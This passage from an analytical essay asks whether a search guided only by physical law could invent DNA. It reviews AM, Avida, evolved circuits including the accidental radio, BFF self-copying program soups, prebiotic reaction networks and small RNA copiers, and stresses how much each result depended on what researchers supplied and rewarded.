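More than 60 years later, the storage element in a 2-terabyte memory card is about five times as wide as Feynman's cube and holds a fifty-seventh as much. Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably count the lecture as a success, because hardly anyone in 1959 expected memories to shrink so far. But Feynman predicted only how small a memory could be, not how it would work, so nobody could have built a memory card from his calculation.

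Feynman also knew that his estimate was safe, because DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. A system that had never heard of DNA could do the same multiplication, but it wouldn't have this evidence that the estimate was safe.

The AI could recover some of it by looking at reproduction. The head of a human sperm cell has a volume of roughly 10 cubic micrometres, enough for about a trillion atoms. At 100 atoms per bit, it could hold around 10 billion bits (the real sequence holds about 6 billion). Everything a child inherits from its father passes through that space, so if the description is long, the cell must store it on the scale of molecules. This would be a strong reason to look for a molecule that carries information, but it wouldn't show which one.

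Yudkowsky and Soares think living things set only a lower limit on what engineers could make. They cite a 1998 design by Robert Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or corundum container one micrometre wide that holds gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural red blood cell of the same volume. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the exact design might well fail.

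They attribute the gap between biology and engineering to how natural selection searches. It builds each new design by modifying an old one, and it has difficulty with changes that are useful only in combination. If an improvement needs five genes, each carried by 10% of a population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five by chance. An engineer can change five things at once. The same designs therefore have very different weights in the formula for evolution and for an engineer, so the fact that evolution produced DNA is weak evidence about what an engineer who needed a memory would choose.

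People tend to foresee the designs that are easiest to analyse. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because they were simpler to analyse than electronic ones. A long, flexible chain in water, such as one of Benner's sulfones, is far harder to predict than a stiff solid. An inventor working only from physical law might foresee a tiny mechanical memory with some confidence but be unable to predict whether a strand of DNA would dissolve, fold up or pair.

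## What open-ended searches have produced

Researchers have run searches for new ideas and designs since the 1970s, mostly on computers but also a few in electronic hardware and test tubes. Several of the searches described here produced things that copy themselves, a large part of what DNA does, though none of the searches set out to invent DNA. The results depended heavily on what the researchers supplied and what they rewarded.

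### A search for interesting mathematics

*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) describes AM, a program that looked for new mathematical concepts without a particular problem to solve. It started with about 100 basic concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM used some heuristics to find things to try and others to judge whether the results were interesting. It kept a list of small tasks with reasons for each, such as generalising the idea of a prime number because primes had turned out to be useful.

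Within an hour, AM reached hundreds of known concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at, but did not prove, the theorem that every whole number above 1 can be broken down into primes in only one way.

Lenat drew AM's heuristics partly from his own experience of research, so the program began with a good deal of a mathematician's judgement. At first he credited the heuristics with AM's success, but in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown put more weight on how AM represented its concepts. Each concept was a short program in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so a small change to one program often produced another meaningful concept.

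For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are the same by comparing their first items and then applying the same test to the rest. Without the comparison of first items, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length. This single deletion brings the program close to the idea of number, whereas in most notations a random deletion would produce nonsense.

Lenat had to design a new language for AM's successor, Eurisko, which worked on other subjects, such as naval fleet design. Haase (1987) noted in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed AM. Haase concluded from Eurisko that a discovery program needs a notation whose form closely matches its meaning. A search for hereditary molecules would also benefit from such a notation, perhaps one in which changing a symbol usually gives another stable molecule, but devising it would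 require a lot of chemical knowledge.

### Rewards for simpler designs

AM had no fixed goal, but a search with a complex goal may need stepping stones, which are intermediate designs that are kept because they are useful in themselves and that make a more complex design reachable. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much stepping stones matter, using a system called Avida. Avida's "organisms" are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time.

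The researchers wrote the first organism by hand. It used 15 of its 50 instructions to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. They started each population with 3,600 copies of this organism and waited to see whether any descendants would perform a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Given 0011 and 0101, for example, it outputs 1001.

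Only one of the 26 available instructions, nand, performed logic. It outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU needs at least five nands, plus instructions that move data, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's processing time by 32. In the main experiment, each of eight simpler functions also multiplied it, by between 2 and 16.

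| What the researchers rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs than those in the first row, about 21.5 million each on average compared with 12.2 million. EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler functions the researchers left out, so no particular one was essential.

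Lenski and colleagues also traced the ancestry of one successful population step by step. The population's first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. Just before EQU appeared, a mutation had broken one of the simpler functions and more than halved the organism's fitness. When the researchers reversed this mutation, EQU disappeared, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed this route.

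*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004; journal version 2006) reported much the same in a model of human invention. The program started with one kind of electronic component, a NAND gate, and a list of useful functions. At each step it wired together up to 12 components at random. If the resulting circuit came closer to one of the listed functions than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer components, the program kept it as a new component for later circuits.

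Given a short list of functions chosen for their use in addition, the program took fewer than 64,000 steps to produce a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are more than 10¹⁷⁷'⁵⁵⁴ possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs, so trying circuits at random would almost certainly not have found this one. But when Arthur and Polak removed the "full adder" (which adds two bits and a carried bit) from the list, the program failed to produce even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

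The choice of intermediate goals made a large difference. With a longer and more varied list, some runs took over 675,000 steps to produce a 4-bit adder. Replacing the intermediate goals with random functions of the same size also gave worse results.

Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say that they had stacked the deck by choosing a complex function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good answer for biology, where the environment supplies the rewards. In a search for inventions, somebody has to supply them, and a person who knows which intermediate goals lead to an 8-bit adder already knows a lot about adders. Similarly, a search that rewarded only a complete system of heredity would probably find nothing. If it rewarded pairing, then copying, then translation into protein, the rewards themselves would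 contain much of the answer.

### The oscillator that became a radio

A reward for an intermediate step can also lead a search away from its goal. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Layzell used ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in many ways. A program tried different switch settings on the real circuit, kept the best and varied them. The circuit was meant to oscillate at 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing.

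In early trials, Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search made no progress because random connections between transistors almost never oscillate. He then also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. With this change, 10 of 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which happened to be steady enough for the two thousandths of a second that the equipment measured. The circuits used the metal tracks on the board as an aerial, though nobody had thought of the tracks as a component.

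Bird and Layzell report a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency, so the radio satisfied the scoring rule but would have been a poor oscillator. Popular accounts tend to make it sound more successful. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, for example, says that the circuit produced a reliable wave, almost indistinguishable from that of an oscillator designed by engineers.

Even the successful oscillators depended on details that nobody had planned. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. A computer simulation of the circuits did not oscillate, even though it included the stray electrical effects that the researchers expected.

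Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have invented the radio, because its programmers would have had to decide in advance which outside signals could affect the circuit. This seems right for a simulation that leaves out radio waves, and it is a good reason to search for hereditary molecules in real chemicals as well as on a computer. But a chemical search has the same weakness as Layzell's scoring rule. If it rewarded anything that multiplied in a flask and contained a long message, a bacterium that drifted in from the air would easily win, and the search would have found existing DNA instead of inventing it.

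### Self-copying programs from random code

Avida's organisms could copy themselves because people had written the first one to do so. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying would appear without a first copier written by people. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in their language, BFF. The instructions could move two pointers along a string, add or subtract one from a byte, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or repeat a section of code.

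In each round, the researchers paired the programs at random and did the following with each pair:

1. They joined the two programs into one string of 128 bytes.
2. They ran the string as a program for a limited number of steps. Since the code and the data were in the same string, the program could overwrite either half.
3. They split the string in two again and returned both halves to the soup.

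The programs got no reward for copying themselves or for anything else. But if a program happened to write a copy of itself over its partner, the next round had two such programs, and the number could keep doubling.

One self-copying program that appeared was a short loop. On each pass it copied one byte, then moved the reading pointer one place right and the writing pointer one place left. This wrote the program into its partner backwards, but the instructions were the same in both directions, so the copy worked too.

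Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 rounds. The default settings changed a small share of bytes at random, so the researchers checked whether this or a lucky starting soup could explain the result:

- **No random changes.** Self-copiers took over about as often. When the researchers also fixed the pattern of pairings in advance, the figure rose to about 50%.
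- **Only 128 rounds.** Self-copiers took over in just 3 of 1,000 runs, so they were rarely present at the start.
- **One working self-copier added at the start.** It took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. The others probably lost it early, since its partner's code could overwrite it.

Whether self-copiers appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allowed one of 25 bytes, but neither version produced a self-copier after billions of program executions. Hand-written self-copiers spread quickly in both, so the difficulty was getting the first one to appear.

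#### What the 2026 follow-up changed

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another, but they could detect a self-copier only after it had spread. In *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a direct test. It runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the result next to new random bytes, and continues this way for five rounds. It repeats this in several separate trials, checking each time whether most of the original program has survived.

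With this test they could count how many programs a search goes through, on average, before the first self-copier appears. They compared the soup with searches that simply generated random programs, using different mixtures of bytes:

| Search | Programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs that run together and modify one another | 5 million |
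| Random programs, with the mixture of bytes that the soup tends to write | 1.7 million |
| Random programs, with instructions making up half the bytes on average | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup found self-copiers about six times as fast as completely random programs did, but the best random search was about 50 times as fast as the soup. Knierim and colleagues put the second figure at 25, apparently because they counted each interaction between two programs once. They conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to find self-copiers in BFF. Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because a program that never meets another has nowhere to copy itself.

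This result agrees with earlier work. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search in Lisp.

The best random search worked so well because its designers used what they knew about self-copiers. Knierim and colleagues raised the frequency of instructions that self-copiers need, and added the number 64 because each program is 64 bytes long. In their version of BFF, that number helps a program place its writing pointer at the start of its partner. These choices gave self-copiers more weight in the search. The soup's designers didn't build in this information, but they did include an instruction that copies a byte.

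Some systems make copying even easier. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe experiments by Walter Fontana in which each program takes another as its input and outputs a third. The simplest self-copier in this setup is a program that outputs whatever it receives, so when given a copy of itself, it produces another. This program often took over the whole population, so it was banned from some experiments.

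### Searches among real molecules

Chemists have searched for the ingredients of life in a similar way. Wołos, Roszak and colleagues (2020) gave a computer six simple substances that were probably present on the early Earth (water, methane, ammonia, nitrogen, hydrogen cyanide and hydrogen sulfide) and the rules of known reactions that could have taken place there. There were 500 of these according to Chemistry World and 614 according to Ball (2021), in *A Computer-Generated Network of Possible Prebiotic Chemistry*. The program worked out what the substances could form, added the products to the list and repeated this for seven generations.

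According to Chemistry World, the program produced almost 35,000 compounds, of which 50, or about one in 700, occur in living things. It found ten routes to the base adenine. An adenine molecule contains exactly the same atoms as five molecules of hydrogen cyanide, which makes this result less surprising. The program also found 24 new routes to biological molecules, and the team confirmed more than 20 of these routes in the laboratory.

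The search did not favor any compounds, so it could not pick out the 50. The team recognized them because biochemists already knew what living things are made of. The team had to recognize them before it could compare them with the rest and find that they tended to be more stable and more soluble in water, with a better balance between the parts of a molecule that give a hydrogen bond and the parts that accept one. A system with no knowledge of life might use such properties to shorten the list, but it would have to guess which properties mattered.

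The network may also leave out important chemistry. Valentina Erastova, who studies the origin of life at the University of Edinburgh, pointed out that it includes only reactions chemists have discovered, and that chemists have explored reactions on mineral surfaces much less than other kinds. Real mixtures seem to pose the same selection problem. *Exploring astrobiology using in silico molecular structure generation* notes that most attempts to make biological molecules without living things yield many compounds that life doesn't use and only some of those it does.

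One compound in the network, iminodiacetic acid, can help make more of itself. It binds to a metal such as manganese and speeds up a cycle of reactions that can turn one molecule of the acid into two, which the team observed in experiments. But the molecule has no sequence that could vary, so it can't pass on information when it multiplies.

#### RNA that copies RNA

Laboratory selection has come closer to producing heredity. Chemists start with a large pool of RNA molecules with random sequences and repeatedly select and copy from it, much as they did with the synthetic polymers described earlier. If they select for the ability to build a new strand of RNA along an existing one, the survivors are RNA molecules that copy RNA, a job proteins do in modern organisms.

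In 2026 Philipp Holliger's group reported a copier of this kind that is only 45 units long. It can make its complementary strand and, in a separate reaction, a copy of itself, though slowly and with very low yields. The researchers supplied it with ready-made pieces of RNA three units long.

Its small size matters because short sequences are easier to find by chance. Even so, there are 4⁴⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible sequences of 45 units, and a pool of 10¹⁵ molecules would contain only about one in a trillion of them. If just one sequence could copy RNA, a search of that size would almost certainly fail, so the result suggests that many sequences can copy RNA or can be improved until they do.

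The experiment provides little evidence about whether a search would arrive at nucleic acids, because the pool contained only RNA from the beginning.

### Copying without a code

Cells translate DNA as well as copying it. The searches that involved copying got different distances towards such a system:

| Search | How copying began | Can copies pass on changes? | What gives the sequence its effect |
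|---|---|---|---|
| Avida | People wrote the first self-copier | Yes | A processor that people supplied |
| BFF | It arose from random code | Yes | A processor that people supplied |
| Iminodiacetic acid | It arose from a cycle of reactions | No, there is no sequence to change | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Selected RNA | Chemists selected for it | Yes, if the changed molecule can still copy | The RNA's own folded shape |

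None of these searches produced a separate description with machinery to translate it. In BFF and Avida, the program that runs is also what gets copied. The researchers decided what each instruction means, and no mutation can change that. A cell uses instructions in its DNA to make the molecules that match triplets to amino acids, so the equivalent in BFF would be programs that had evolved their own processor. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a separate description, but he designed it rather than finding it by search.

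Copying seems to arise much more readily than translation because it needs fewer parts. A short loop is enough in BFF, and a single folded molecule can copy RNA. Translation needs a message, a code and machinery that follows the code, and most of these would be of little use alone. Lenski's experiment suggests that such a combination will evolve only if the parts have other uses first. RNA could supply some of these parts, since it can both store a sequence and carry out reactions, but none of these experiments tested whether that leads to a code.

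The absence of a code is also only weak evidence that codes are hard to find, because most of these searches gave a code no advantage. Every byte in BFF is equally easy to copy, so a program that copied itself through a separate description would be longer and slower than one that copied itself directly. Cells benefit from a code because proteins are very good at carrying out reactions but very hard to copy. A better test would include one material that is easy to copy but does little and another that does a lot but can't be copied, and would run long enough to see whether anything came to connect them.
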